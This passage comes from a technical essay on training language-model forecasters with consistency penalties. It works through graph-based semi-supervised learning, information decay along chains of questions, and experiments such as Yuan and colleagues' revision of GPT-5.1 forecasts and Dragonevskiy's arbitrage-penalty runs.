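Number the questions 0, 1, 2 and so on. Question 0 has resolved, and its forecast equals its outcome. Neighboring questions should have equal forecasts, as two wordings of one question should, so each link adds a penalty of c(pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁)². (A negation becomes an equality if someone rewrites one of the two questions in the opposite sense.) Each open question also has a proximity term, m(pᵢ − uᵢ)², where uᵢ is its starting forecast. At the minimum, the pulls on each forecast balance:

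m(pᵢ − uᵢ) + c(pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁) + c(pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁) = 0.

Let dᵢ be the difference that the answer to question 0 makes to forecast i, meaning its value after a yes minus its value after a no. The starting forecasts are the same in both cases, so they cancel:

dᵢ₋₁ + dᵢ₊₁ = (2 + m/c) dᵢ.

A difference that shrinks by the same factor r at every link satisfies this equation if

r + 1/r = 2 + m/c.

If r solves this equation, so does 1/r, but in a long chain only the solution below 1 makes sense, because the other would make the influence grow with distance. With m = c, r is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. After five links, 0.382⁵ is about 0.008, so the answer to question 0 moves the fifth forecast by less than one percentage point. If the chain stops at question 5, the last forecast moves slightly more, by 1/89 or about 1.1 points, because no further neighbor holds it back.

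The influence fades only because the loss function also penalizes moving away from the starting forecasts, so the amount of fading depends on the weights. Probability theory doesn't require any fading. If the questions are six wordings of one question, a yes on any of them should take all the others to 1.

| m/c | r | Influence left after five links |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.084 | 0.0004% |
| 1 | 0.382 | 0.8% |
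| 0.1 | 0.730 | 21% |
| 0.01 | 0.905 | 61% |

When m/c is small, r is close to 1 − √(m/c), so cutting the proximity weight m to about a quarter doubles the number of links that the influence can cross. As m approaches zero, r approaches 1 and every forecast in the chain moves to the resolved answer.

A second resolved question at the far end changes the picture. In the next table, forecasts 1 to 4 all start at 0.5.

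| Question 0 | Question 5 | Proximity weight | Forecasts 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Open | m = c | 0.69, 0.57, 0.53, 0.51 |
| Yes | Yes | m = c | 0.70, 0.60, 0.60, 0.70 |
| Yes | No | m = c | 0.68, 0.55, 0.45, 0.32 |
| Yes | No | Close to zero | 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 |

If the two ends resolve differently, at least one of the five equalities must be false, but the loss doesn't show which one. Without a proximity term, minimizing the loss spreads the contradiction evenly, leaving a gap of 0.2 at each link.

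Exponential decay of this kind is common. The chain's forecasts solve linear equations that each involve only a question and its neighbors. Demko, Moss and Smith (1984), in *Decay rates for inverses of band matrices*, prove that a change's effect on the solution of such a system decays exponentially with distance. *On Local Computation for Optimization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) derives a decay rate of (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) for optimization problems with linear constraints, where κ is a condition number, which measures how unevenly a system responds in different directions. Setting κ = 1 + 4c/m gives exactly the chain's r. *Exponential Decay of Sensitivity in Graph-Structured Nonlinear Programs* (2021) extends the result to nonlinear problems on networks, under conditions on their curvature and constraints.

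These theorems apply directly to forecasts that can change separately, but only by analogy to those of a language model, because its shared parameters let an outcome influence the forecast on a distant question without that influence passing along the chain.

### Random walks on a network of questions

Most sets of questions form a network, with several routes between any two of them. *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, 2003) uses such networks to classify images and texts when only a few have labels. Each item is a node, and similar items have stronger links. The method fixes the labeled nodes at 0 or 1 and chooses the other values to minimize the sum of squared differences across links, weighted by link strength. This amounts to an equality penalty on every link with no proximity term.

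At the minimum, each unlabeled node's value is the weighted average of its neighbors' values. Values with this property are called harmonic. Each value is also the probability that a random walk starting at that node, and following links in proportion to their weights, reaches a node labeled 1 before one labeled 0. Each unlabeled value is therefore an average of the labels, weighted by the probability that the walk reaches each labeled node first.

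A small example has three open questions, A, B and C, and two resolved ones, Y (yes) and N (no). Equal links join Y to A, Y to B, A to B, B to C, and C to N. Averaging the neighbors gives

- A = (1 + B)/2
- B = (1 + A + C)/3
- C = (B + 0)/2.

Substituting the first and last equations into the middle one gives 3B = 1.5 + B, so B = 0.75, A = 0.875 and C = 0.375. The walk gives the same value for C. Half the walkers from C step straight to N. The other half step to B, and three quarters of those reach Y first, so 0.375 of all walkers from C reach Y first.

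Zhu and colleagues also describe a way to include another classifier's predictions, which works just like a proximity term. They give each unlabeled node an extra neighbor labeled with the other classifier's prediction, and a walker may stop at that neighbor. If A, B and C each have a starting forecast of 0.5 and m = c, their values become about 0.717, 0.65 and 0.383.

The walk also explains the chain's decay factor. With m = c, a walker on a long chain has three equally likely moves: one question closer to question 0, one question further away, or a stop at the current question's starting forecast. Let h be the probability of ever getting one question closer. After a step away, the walker has to get closer twice, so

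h = 1/3 + h²/3.

The solution below 1 is 0.382, the same as r. A walker who starts at question 5 has to succeed five times in a row to reach the outcome.

### Almost constant answers with spikes

*Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian* (Nadler, Srebro and Zhou, 2009) proves that the harmonic method can fail completely as the number of unlabeled points grows, even though those points show more of the network's structure. The result applies to points scattered at random in a space of two or more dimensions, with links between nearby points and a fixed number of labels. An answer that matches each label with a narrow spike, but is nearly constant and therefore useless everywhere else, can bring the penalty as close to zero as desired.

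The dimension d matters because it determines how a spike's penalty changes with its width. A spike of height 1 and width w has a slope of about 1/w and fills a volume proportional to wᵈ, so its total penalty, the squared slope times the volume, is proportional to wᵈ⁻². In one dimension, halving the width doubles the penalty, and the best answer changes gradually between labels. In three dimensions, halving the width halves the penalty, which approaches zero as the spike narrows. In two dimensions, the penalty of this simple spike is the same at any width, but Nadler and colleagues construct a logarithmic spike whose penalty still falls to zero.

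One simulation used 3,000 points drawn from two overlapping clusters, with two points labeled −1 in one cluster and two labeled +1 in the other. Almost all the computed values were close to zero, and classifying points by sign gave an error rate of 45%. The random walk takes so long to reach a labeled point that the label it reaches barely depends on where it started. The result also holds when a squared-error term replaces the fixed labels, so it covers a loss that combines a Brier score with a smoothness penalty.

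*Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates* (Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe, 2020) examines how many labels are enough by comparing the share of labeled points, β, with the typical length of a link, ε. A random walker needs about 1/β steps to find a label and travels a distance of about ε/√β in that time. If the whole space is 1 unit wide and links are 0.02 long, labeling 1% of the points keeps this distance to about 0.2, so each value reflects nearby labels. Labeling only 0.01% raises it to about 2, so the walker crosses the whole space before finding a label. The paper's theorems place the boundary between these two cases where β is of the order of ε². The theorems hold in the limit of very many points, so these figures are only a rough guide.

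### Generating linked questions in bulk

Developers can easily produce more linked questions than they have outcomes for. Suppose a program writes 10,000 versions of a fusion question by combining 100 deadlines with 100 levels of electricity output. The training loss averages the squared difference between forecasts on neighboring versions over all 19,800 links in this grid. Two versions far apart then resolve, one yes and one no.

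If those two forecasts match their outcomes and the other 9,998 stay at 0.5, the Brier score is zero. Forecasts differ across only eight links, by 0.5 each, so the average penalty is 8 × 0.25/19,800, or about 0.0001. Adjusting the other forecasts can lower the loss by at most that much. A proximity term would further favor leaving them at 0.5. Rules that only order forecasts, such as those for nested events, do little to prevent this, because equal forecasts also satisfy them.

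The result by Nadler and colleagues applies here only by analogy. Their points are random samples from a smooth distribution, whereas a developer chooses which questions to generate, and a language model might generalize from the two outcomes in ways that the grid doesn't represent. The risk is also smaller when every question is close to an outcome, as in the small clusters that Yuan and colleagues used. Adding another such cluster with its own outcome is different from adding thousands of questions around the same outcome.

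### Higher-order penalties and Poisson learning

One fix is to penalize bends as well as slopes. If the penalty applies to the k-th derivative, a spike of width w adds about wᵈ⁻²ᵏ to the penalty, which grows as the spike narrows whenever k is greater than d/2. *Local High-order Regularization on Data Manifolds* (2016) credits Zhou and Belkin with the first method designed to prevent spikes this way. Their penalty uses powers of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that measures how much each node's value differs from its neighbors' values, and higher powers penalize higher derivatives. *Consistency of Fractional Graph-Laplacian Regularization in Semi-Supervised Learning with Finite Labels* (2023) allows orders that aren't whole numbers and also identifies d/2 as the order above which the limiting solution must be continuous.

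Ten-dimensional data would therefore need an order above five. Nadler and colleagues point out that the relevant dimension is usually unknown, and it's hard to say what it would be for a set of forecasting questions. Smooth curves can also overshoot the points they pass through, so a higher-order penalty could produce probabilities above 1 or below 0. The rules of probability also don't require forecasts to change smoothly from one question to the next.

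A related fix is to raise each difference to a power p greater than 2, which penalizes the steep sides of a spike more heavily. This prevents spikes if p is greater than d and the links are short enough.

In *Poisson Learning*, Calder, Cook and colleagues (2020) found that much of the failure comes from a shift in level. They tested the harmonic method on 70,000 images of handwritten digits, with one labeled image for each of the ten digits. It classified only 16.1% correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. The values were nearly constant, close to an average of the labels weighted by how strongly each labeled image was connected, so the digit with the best-connected example tended to be chosen for almost every image. When the researchers subtracted the constant before choosing a digit, accuracy rose to 85.9%, so the low slopes around the spikes still contained useful information.

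Poisson learning reverses the direction of the walk. Walkers start at each labeled point, carrying its label minus the average label, and each node adds up the values its visitors carry. Once the walkers have spread evenly over the network, their contributions cancel, so only the earlier, more informative visits affect the totals. This method reached 90.2% accuracy with one label per digit. *Follow the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026) still treats it as the strongest classical method in its tests with very few labels. *Robust Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning via p-Conductances* (2025) proposes a method that generalizes both Poisson learning and the use of higher powers.

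Poisson learning can rank nodes without giving them probabilities. In the five-question network, it gives A, B and C values of about 0.27, 0.10 and −0.40. The order is the same as before, and the signs classify A and B as yes and C as no. But a forecaster who needs a probability for C has to convert −0.40 into one using outcomes on comparable questions. Nadler and colleagues similarly object that when predictions are nearly constant, a good threshold may separate the classes, but the values don't meaningfully measure confidence.

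### Information lost between questions

Better weights or a different penalty can reduce the decay that training causes, but they can't recover information that the early answers never contained. Suppose an early question S is related to a late question L only through an intermediate question M. The data-processing inequality implies that the answer to S can't provide more information about L than the answer to M would. Information here means mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one answer from learning another. For a yes-or-no question with even odds, mutual information is at most one bit.

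Each noisy link in a chain loses some information. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) surveys results of this kind. When each answer differs from the previous one with probability δ, independently of the other links, each link preserves at most a fraction (1 − 2δ)² of the information. Correlations multiply along the chain, so the correlation between the two ends is (1 − 2δ)ᵏ after k links. In a deduction, by contrast, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties.

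In the next table, each answer in the chain matches its neighbor 90% of the time, so 1 − 2δ = 0.8, and every question starts at even odds. The last column gives the expected Brier score on L for someone who knows the answer to S and makes the best possible forecast from it.

| Links between S and L | Correlation | Probability that the answers match | Best expected Brier score on L |
|---|---|---|---|
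| 1 | 0.80 | 90% | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 66% | 0.223 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 55% | 0.247 |

A forecaster who always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. At ten links, even a perfect forecaster gains almost nothing from S. Unlike r, the factor of 0.8 describes how the events are related, so no choice of training weights can change it.

Several routes can carry more information than one. Polyanskiy and Wu calculate an upper limit by imagining that each question along the way is kept with probability (1 − 2δ)², here 0.64, and otherwise deleted. The share of information that gets through can't exceed the probability that at least one complete route survives. For a single chain of five links, this limit is 0.64⁵, or about 0.11. For ten separate chains from L to ten early questions, it is about 0.68. But if all ten pass through the same question next to L, the limit can't exceed 0.64, however many chains are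 added beyond that question.

### When many weak branches still carry a signal

If the routes keep branching, their number can grow fast enough to make up for the loss on each one. In *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model*, Evans, Kenyon and colleagues (2000) analyze a tree whose root holds a random bit. Each node passes its bit to its children, and each child flips it with a fixed probability. The problem is to recover the root's bit from the bits at a distant level. In a forecasting version, L would be the root and the resolved early questions would be that distant level.

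If every node has b children, level n has bⁿ nodes. Each has at most θ²ⁿ bits of information about the root, where θ = 1 − 2δ, so together they have at most (bθ²)ⁿ bits. If bθ² is below 1, this total shrinks towards zero even as the number of nodes grows. Evans and colleagues prove that if bθ² is above 1, the probability of recovering the root's bit stays above one half by some fixed margin, however deep the tree.

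With two children per node, the threshold falls where a child matches its parent about 85.4% of the time. At 90%, bθ² is 1.28. Ten levels down there are 1,024 nodes, and each matches the root only about 55% of the time. But a lower bound by Evans and colleagues implies that the root's bit can be recovered from the whole level at least 71.9% of the time, at any depth. At 80%, bθ² is 0.72, and the 1,024 nodes together contain less than 0.04 bits of information about the root.

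*Broadcasting on trees near criticality* (2020) shows that recovery above the threshold is still possible when the bits at the last level are noisy. Lee (2026), in *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet*, studies labels with many possible values. Each child copies its parent with probability λ and otherwise draws a label at random. For a yes-or-no label, λ = 0.6 means matching 80% of the time, which is too weak with two children. As the number of possible labels grows without limit, the condition becomes bλ > 1, which two children satisfy because 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Two separate branches are unlikely to show the same rare label by chance, so a match is strong evidence of a common source. Lee proves that the accuracy approaches the noise-free level even if each observed label is almost always wrong, provided the errors are spread thinly over the other labels and the tree is deep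 enough.

By analogy, early questions with detailed answers, such as a date or a quantity, might remain informative over more links than yes-or-no questions. But these theorems assume that errors on different branches are independent and that the branches never rejoin. A thousand early questions about fusion could all depend on the same government budget or reactor design, in which case their errors would not cancel.

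The best guess about the root also depends on how strong each link is. As in the latent-variable market, we can't use early outcomes to measure the strength of the links that lead directly to L.

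## Experiments that train on outcomes and constraints together

Researchers first combined known answers with logical constraints to train classifiers. A classifier often has a few labeled examples, many unlabeled ones, and rules about which labels can occur together. Forecasters similarly have a few resolved questions and many linked unresolved ones, so the classifier results suggest when constraints are likely to help. Two experiments from 2026 use the same combination to train language models' probabilities.

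### Classifiers with few labels

The semantic loss of Xu and colleagues penalizes a network for giving probability to forbidden combinations of labels. It helped most when labels were scarce. On pictures of clothing, where each picture has exactly one label, it raised accuracy from 69.5% to 86.7% with 100 labeled pictures and from 80.9% to 89.7% with 1,000. With every training picture labeled, accuracy was about 90% with or without it.

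Much of this kind of gain may come from making the model more confident rather than from enforcing the logical constraint. On the handwritten digits described earlier, Xu and colleagues also tried a simpler penalty on uncertain answers, and it gained almost 18 points, compared with 20 for the semantic loss.

They also tested a harder constraint. A network had to find the shortest path through a small grid by predicting whether each segment was on that path. Adding the semantic loss raised the share of answers that formed a valid path from 7.0% to 69.9%, and the share that were completely correct from 5.6% to 28.5%, so most of the additional valid paths were wrong. Accuracy on individual segments fell slightly, from 85.9% to 83.1%.

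Ahmed, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data for Entity-Relation Extraction through Probabilistic Constraint Satisfaction*, used the same loss to extract facts from sentences. Their example is "Oswald shot JFK". Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

- Oswald is a person: 0.3 (otherwise a location)
- JFK is a person: 0.1 (otherwise a location)
- The relation is "kill": 0.6 (otherwise "lives in")

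The rules allow only two combinations: a person kills a person, or a person lives in a location. If the three answers are independent, the first has a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.018 and the second 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.108. Training raises their sum, 0.126, which correctly makes Oswald more likely to be a person. But it also wrongly makes "kill" less likely, because the model gives a probability of 0.9 that JFK is a place. The rules don't determine which of the conflicting predictions is wrong, so labeled examples have to correct this mistake.

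The constraints still helped on average. The table shows the F1 score for complete facts, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed facts and false ones.

| Labeled examples per class | Labels only | Labels only, constraints enforced on the final answers | Semantic loss in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.9 | 7.6 | 12.9 |
| 15 | 15.1 | 19.0 | 30.1 |
| 75 | 33.0 | 37.4 | 38.8 |

Correcting the finished model's answers achieved most of the gain with 75 examples per class, but training on the constraints did much better with 3 or 15.

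The closest parallel to a resolved question informing an unresolved one is in Calanzone, Teso and Vergari's *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2025). They trained a language model on facts such as "an albatross is a bird" and rules such as "if it is a bird, it is an animal", then tested it on the conclusions. The untrained model had an F1 score of 0.90 out of 1. Ordinary training on the starting facts alone reduced this to 0.01, because about 90% of the facts were false and the model learned to answer "false" to almost everything. Training on the facts and rules together gave a score of 0.98. When ordinary training included a tenth of all the labels, including some for the conclusions, both methods scored 0.97.

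These rules were strict implications, so a true starting fact proved its conclusion and the loss could act much like a label. A conditional forecast such as the 0.6 for L given S would leave L uncertain even if S were true. The benefit was also specific to the type of link used in training. Training a larger model only on implications raised its score for facts from 0.27 to 0.98, but cut its consistency between statements and their negations from 0.34 to 0.01. Training on implications and negations together gave 0.75 for facts and 0.82 for consistency with negations.

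However, constraints don't always help when labels are scarce. Buleshnyi, Polova and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification*, hid some of the labels in 11 datasets and penalized forbidden label combinations on the unlabeled examples. Most of the effects were small. On one dataset, the penalty raised accuracy by 5.4% with half the labels hidden but lowered it by 12.4% with 95% hidden. On another, it lowered accuracy by 70.5% with 90% hidden. They conclude that constraints help only when there is enough labeled data. *Prototype-Rule Neurosymbolic Regularization for Rank-Constrained Tensor Neural Networks under Label Scarcity* (2026) reports effects ranging from a gain of 8.8 percentage points to a loss of 0.6, and the gains did not grow steadily as labels became scarcer.

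The example of Oswald and JFK suggests one reason for such mixed results. A constraint tends to move a model towards the permitted combination that the model already rates as most likely. This helps or harms accuracy depending on whether that combination is usually right.

### Revising GPT-5.1's forecasts

Yuan and colleagues tested the combination on real forecasting questions. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the linked questions in each cluster, and GPT-5.1 forecast each question separately, using only web sources published before the question's release. The researchers then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller model with downloadable weights, to revise the forecasts in light of GPT-5.1's reasoning.

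The original questions came from ForecastBench. Some originated on prediction platforms such as Polymarket, and others were about regularly updated data such as economic statistics and share prices. All the training questions resolved before March 1, 2026. The test questions came out between May 10 and July 5, after the Qwen model was released, so its original training couldn't have included their outcomes.

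The test had 243 market questions and 1,344 dataset questions. Yuan and colleagues weighted the two groups' average scores equally, so each market question counted about five and a half times as much as a dataset question. The average Brier score fell 9.3%, from 0.1517 to 0.1375. Three training runs with different random seeds gave reductions between 8.7% and 9.8%. The reduction was 11.1% on market questions and 7.7% on dataset questions.

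Coherence improved far more. The sum of GPT-5.1's forecasts for a question and its opposite typically differed from 1 by about 0.22 before the revision and by 0.07 afterwards. Average violations fell by 89% for negations, 90% for partitions and 83% for nested events.

Wrong links probably don't explain these results, since the researchers checked the links by hand and found no errors. Language models may be worse at writing less familiar constraints. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* that success depended on how detailed the constraint's description was, although mistakes in the resulting formulas sometimes did little damage to predictions.

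### Opposites that training never scored

The outcome of each original question determines the outcome of its opposite, so Yuan and colleagues could check whether forecasts on the opposites improved too. The average Brier score on the opposites fell 20%, from 0.1765 to 0.1411, about twice the improvement on the original questions.

GPT-5.1 had done worse on the opposites than on the originals, which explains most of this larger drop. If the forecasts for a question and its opposite add up to 1, both get the same Brier score. Replacing each forecast for an opposite with 1 minus the forecast for its original would therefore have lowered the average Brier score from 0.1765 to 0.1517, a 14% improvement without any training.

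The trained model improved on that simple correction by another 0.0106. It improved by 0.0141 on the original questions, so about three quarters of that gain also appeared on the opposites. This is encouraging, but it could have happened without the consistency loss, because the model was given the same reasoning and used the same parameters when it revised both forecasts.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

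To find out what caused the gains, Yuan and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and compared it with simpler alternatives. The table shows changes relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts. Sum violations cover negations and partitions.

| Method | Brier score | Sum violations | Nesting violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No consistency loss | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
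| No reasoning from GPT-5.1 | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Ten attempts at one question, no linked questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 in place of the trained model | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 instructed to satisfy every constraint | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Removing the consistency loss didn't make the forecasts less accurate. The small difference in its favor could easily be due to chance (p = 0.70). The change also doubled the weight on the Brier score, from 0.33 to 0.66, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the consistency loss.

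Even without the consistency loss, violations fell by about half for sums and by more than a third for nested events. The model still had access to the linked questions, and better forecasts tend to contradict each other less. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that reinforcement learning also made another forecasting model more consistent on most checks.

Removing the reasoning hurt much more, shrinking the improvement to 2.7%, even though the model still received the questions and GPT-5.1's probabilities and still trained on outcomes. That is about the same as the 2.8% from moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent ones, which requires no training. The trained model evidently needed the reasoning to judge which forecasts to change. When two election forecasts conflict, for instance, one may rest on recent polls and the other on how the parties choose their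 candidates, and the probabilities alone don't contain that information.

In another run, the model read ten separate attempts at the same question instead of reasoning from linked questions, and its forecasts improved by 8.9%. The difference between this improvement and the full method's is also well within chance. Each attempt included a new search and explanation, so the model could compare evidence without seeing any other question. This result weakens the case that the accuracy gain came mainly from relationships between events.

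The experiment can't isolate the value of training on outcomes, because Yuan and colleagues never trained Qwen without the Brier term. They did test an untrained model, GPT-5.1, which improved by 5.8% when it reread its own forecasts and reasoning for a whole cluster. Qwen trained with the full method did better, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.17) or to the use of different models.

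The last two rows show again that perfect coherence is weak evidence of accuracy. Both methods removed every violation, but one improved the Brier score and the other worsened it. General statistical corrections had little effect. Moving each forecast towards its cluster's average improved the score by 0.9%, and making all forecasts more extreme worsened it by 1.7%.

### Where a consistency loss could still have helped

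These accuracy comparisons cover only the original questions, which were scored directly in training. A consistency loss can help more on unscored questions, so the most relevant comparison would be how each version of the method did on the opposites. Yuan and colleagues report that only for the full method.

The published figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose the forecasts for a question and its opposite add up to 1 + e. The error on the opposite then equals e minus the error on the original, so

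average score on opposites = average score on originals + average e² − 2 × average of (e × error on the original).

The last term measures how much of the gap comes from mistakes in the original forecasts. It cancelled about 47% of the average e² for GPT-5.1's forecasts and about 31% for the full method.

Without the consistency loss, the average score on originals was 0.1370 and the average e² was 0.0223. If the last term cancelled 31% to 47% of the average e², the score on opposites would be between 0.149 and 0.152, which is 14% to 16% better than GPT-5.1, compared with 20% for the full method. The consistency loss may have improved forecasts on the unscored questions by around 0.01 while making no clear difference to the scored ones. This estimate depends on an assumption about how the errors are related, and confirming it would require the ablation's own forecasts.

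Even a confirmed gain would provide little evidence about forecasts on questions decades away. A question and its opposite resolve at the same time, and exact logic connects them. The experiment contained no conditional forecasts like those linking an early fusion plant to fusion's share of electricity in 2050. The linked questions were all close variants of the originals, so the experiment also didn't test influence across a long chain of questions.

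The questions also had short horizons. The first test questions, from May 2026, had resolved by the time the paper appeared later that year. Training on such questions may help a model recognize good reasoning about the next few months, but this experiment doesn't show whether the same judgment works for reasoning about the next 25 years.

### Collapse under arbitrage training

In a preprint, Dragonevskiy tested more directly what happens when linked statements have no scores, using factual statements instead of forecasts. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model gave probabilities for statements about subjects such as capital cities and mountain heights, for their negations, and for the same statements in two question formats, one in Russian and one in English.

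In some runs, Dragonevskiy trained the model only on facts with known answers. Other runs added a penalty equal to the profit an arbitrageur could guarantee by betting on a statement and its negation, or on one statement at two different prices. Dragonevskiy calculated the best such bets exactly. The model was then tested on new facts and on chain questions, which require combining two comparisons, such as "A is older than B" and "B is older than C".

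The penalty reduced the median profit on negations from 0.331 to 0.003 per dollar staked. But average accuracy fell from 86.2% to 78.9% on new facts and from 95.0% to 70.4% on chain questions. The four runs with the penalty varied widely. One did as well as the runs without it, while two collapsed and did no better than chance on chain questions.

The collapse happened even though every run also trained on facts with known answers, so accuracy on those facts was not enough to keep the linked statements informative. In forecasting, scoring resolved questions may also fail to prevent coherent but uninformative answers to unresolved ones.

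Image classifiers can take similar shortcuts. In one experiment from *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), a network learns to recognize digits without labeled examples of 6. The only information it gets about 6s is a rule that if the rotated image is a 9, the original must be a 6. The network can satisfy this rule without learning to recognize a 6 if it never identifies a rotated image as a 9. The researchers therefore measure separately how often the network avoids identifying the rotated image as a 9 and how often it identifies the original as a 6.

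Some training methods without labels avoid this problem because the model's existing knowledge limits which answers it can choose. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) discusses methods that use only questions and a pretrained model, yet matched training on true answers. The paper uses "coherence" to mean the probability the model assigns to all its answers taken together, not whether they obey the laws of probability. It describes the whole process as semi-supervised because pretraining supplied the information. Dragonevskiy's arbitrage penalty contains no such knowledge, so both correct and uninformative answers can satisfy it.

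### Adding scores to the linked statements

In a second experiment, Dragonevskiy added a Brier score for linked statements whose truth was known, covering both a statement and its negation. A later experiment kept the Brier score but removed the arbitrage penalty. All the runs in the table trained on known facts, and the table's last two columns show accuracy.

| Added to training on known facts | Median profit on negations | Average profit between formats | New facts | Chain questions |
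|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% | 94.0% |
| Arbitrage penalty and Brier score | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% | 91.4% |
| Brier score only | 0.118 | 0.137 | not reported | not reported |

Eight of the ten runs with both terms met Dragonevskiy's test for stability. One of the other two got substantially worse, and the other narrowly missed the threshold for chain questions. Coherence improved greatly, and average accuracy stayed close to its level without the two terms.

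The Brier score probably did much to prevent collapse, but Dragonevskiy also reduced the weight on the arbitrage penalty from 1 to 0.3 and kept the version of the model that did best on a validation test run at regular intervals. The lower weight doesn't seem to have been essential, since four more runs with the original weight averaged 85.0% on facts and 95.1% on chain questions. But those runs also used the validation test, which included accuracy and so could have filtered out versions that had started to collapse.

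The runs without the arbitrage penalty separate the two terms' effects on coherence. Training on the Brier score alone reduced the median profit on negations by more than half, as expected, because it trained the model toward the right answer for both a question and its negation. It did not reduce disagreement between the Russian and English formats, so that improvement came from the arbitrage penalty. Dragonevskiy gives no accuracy figures for these runs, so they can't show whether the penalty also made the model more accurate.

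Moving the untrained model's answers to the nearest coherent values raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of negated statements, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs in different formats. The drop is consistent with the projection guarantee, which applies to the total Brier score and not to accuracy, the share of answers on the right side of 0.5.

The result with both terms also held in a second type of model, Phi-3.5, where five of six runs were stable. It was less reliable in a model with 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs collapsed to 51.3% accuracy on facts despite the Brier score. In four further runs, either a smaller arbitrage penalty or a heavier Brier score prevented collapse, and accuracy on facts was between 76% and 80%. This shows that the balance between the two terms matters, but two runs at each setting are too few to determine the best balance.

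Larger models can also appear coherent because they are overconfident. Before any training, the 7-billion-parameter model showed almost no incoherence on many tests, but it was nearly certain about almost everything, including matters it had little basis to judge.

This remedy would be hard to apply to distant forecasts because it used known answers on both sides of many links. Questions about 2050 have no answers to score yet, which makes them more like the statements about invented people and places that Dragonevskiy also included. A probability of 0.5 was reasonable for those statements because no evidence existed. But there is evidence about whether fusion will succeed by 2050, so a forecast of 0.5 could be coherent and still ignore most of what the forecaster knows.

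## Gains on unresolved questions without a consistency loss

A language model uses the same weights, or internal settings, for every question, so training on resolved questions can change its forecasts about 2050 even without a consistency loss. Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy did not fall when they removed their consistency loss, so any gain on an unresolved question might have come from training on resolved questions alone.

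### How one answer moves another through shared weights

A toy model has a few weights, all starting at 0. It adds up the weights that apply to a question to get the log-odds of its forecast p, ln(p/(1 − p)), so every forecast starts at 0.5. Question A, which has two weights, then resolves no. One training step on the Brier score, with a step size of 2, lowers both weights by 0.5.

| Question | Weights it uses | Forecast after the step |
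|---|---|---|
| A: Will a fusion pilot plant meet next year's deadline? | fusion, deadlines | 0.27 |
| L: Will fusion supply a tenth of some country's electricity in 2050? | fusion, electricity | 0.38 |
| B: Will a new bridge open on schedule? | deadlines, bridges | 0.38 |

L and B fall by the same amount, although a delay at a fusion plant is surely better evidence about fusion than about a bridge. For small steps, the general rule is

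change in L's log-odds ≈ −(step size) × (slope of A's Brier score) × K(A, L).

The slope is with respect to A's log-odds. K(A, L) is the sum, over all the weights, of each weight's effect on A's log-odds times its effect on L's. K is large when the model calculates the two answers in similar ways, and that similarity may have little to do with how the events are related.

If the toy model used the same two weights, with the same signs, for the negated question, "Will the plant miss its deadline?", that forecast would also fall to 0.27. The two forecasts, which were coherent at first because they added up to 1, would then add up to 0.54.

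Training can also change a large model's habits of reasoning, such as checking how often similar projects ran late. Some of these habits should help at any horizon, but others won't. For example, an event with a 2% chance of happening each year has about a 40% chance within 25 years. A model that learned to answer "almost certainly not" on one-year questions would be right about next year but badly wrong about the 25-year period.

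### OpenForecaster and the 2028 questions

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a model on outcomes alone, then tested its coherence on distant questions. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. They added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus.

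The model, Qwen3-8B, gave a best guess for each news question and a probability q that the guess was right. The reward was 2 − (1 − q)² for a correct guess and −q² for a wrong one. On the Metaculus questions, the reward was the negative Brier score. Neither reward included a comparison of forecasts on different questions.

The trained model, OpenForecaster-8B, was then evaluated on a test that Paleka and colleagues had designed for forecasts without outcomes. The test combines 900 machine-written questions that resolve by the end of 2028 into 3,000 groups, and the forecasts in each group should obey one of their ten rules. A language model helped screen out pointless combinations, such as SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Each group's score is the profit an arbitrageur could guarantee against a logarithmic market maker with b = $1. Forecasts of 0.5 for a question and 0.6 for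 its negation score about 0.01.

| Rule | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction ("P and Q") | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Implication | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Same question, reworded | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| Conditional forecasts combined into one probability | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten rules | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

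On a second measure, which allows for random noise in the forecasts, the overall improvement was only 4%. The paper's main text gives improvements of 44% and 19%, which don't match its detailed results. The researchers' summary post, *OpenForecaster*, repeats the 15% and 4% figures.

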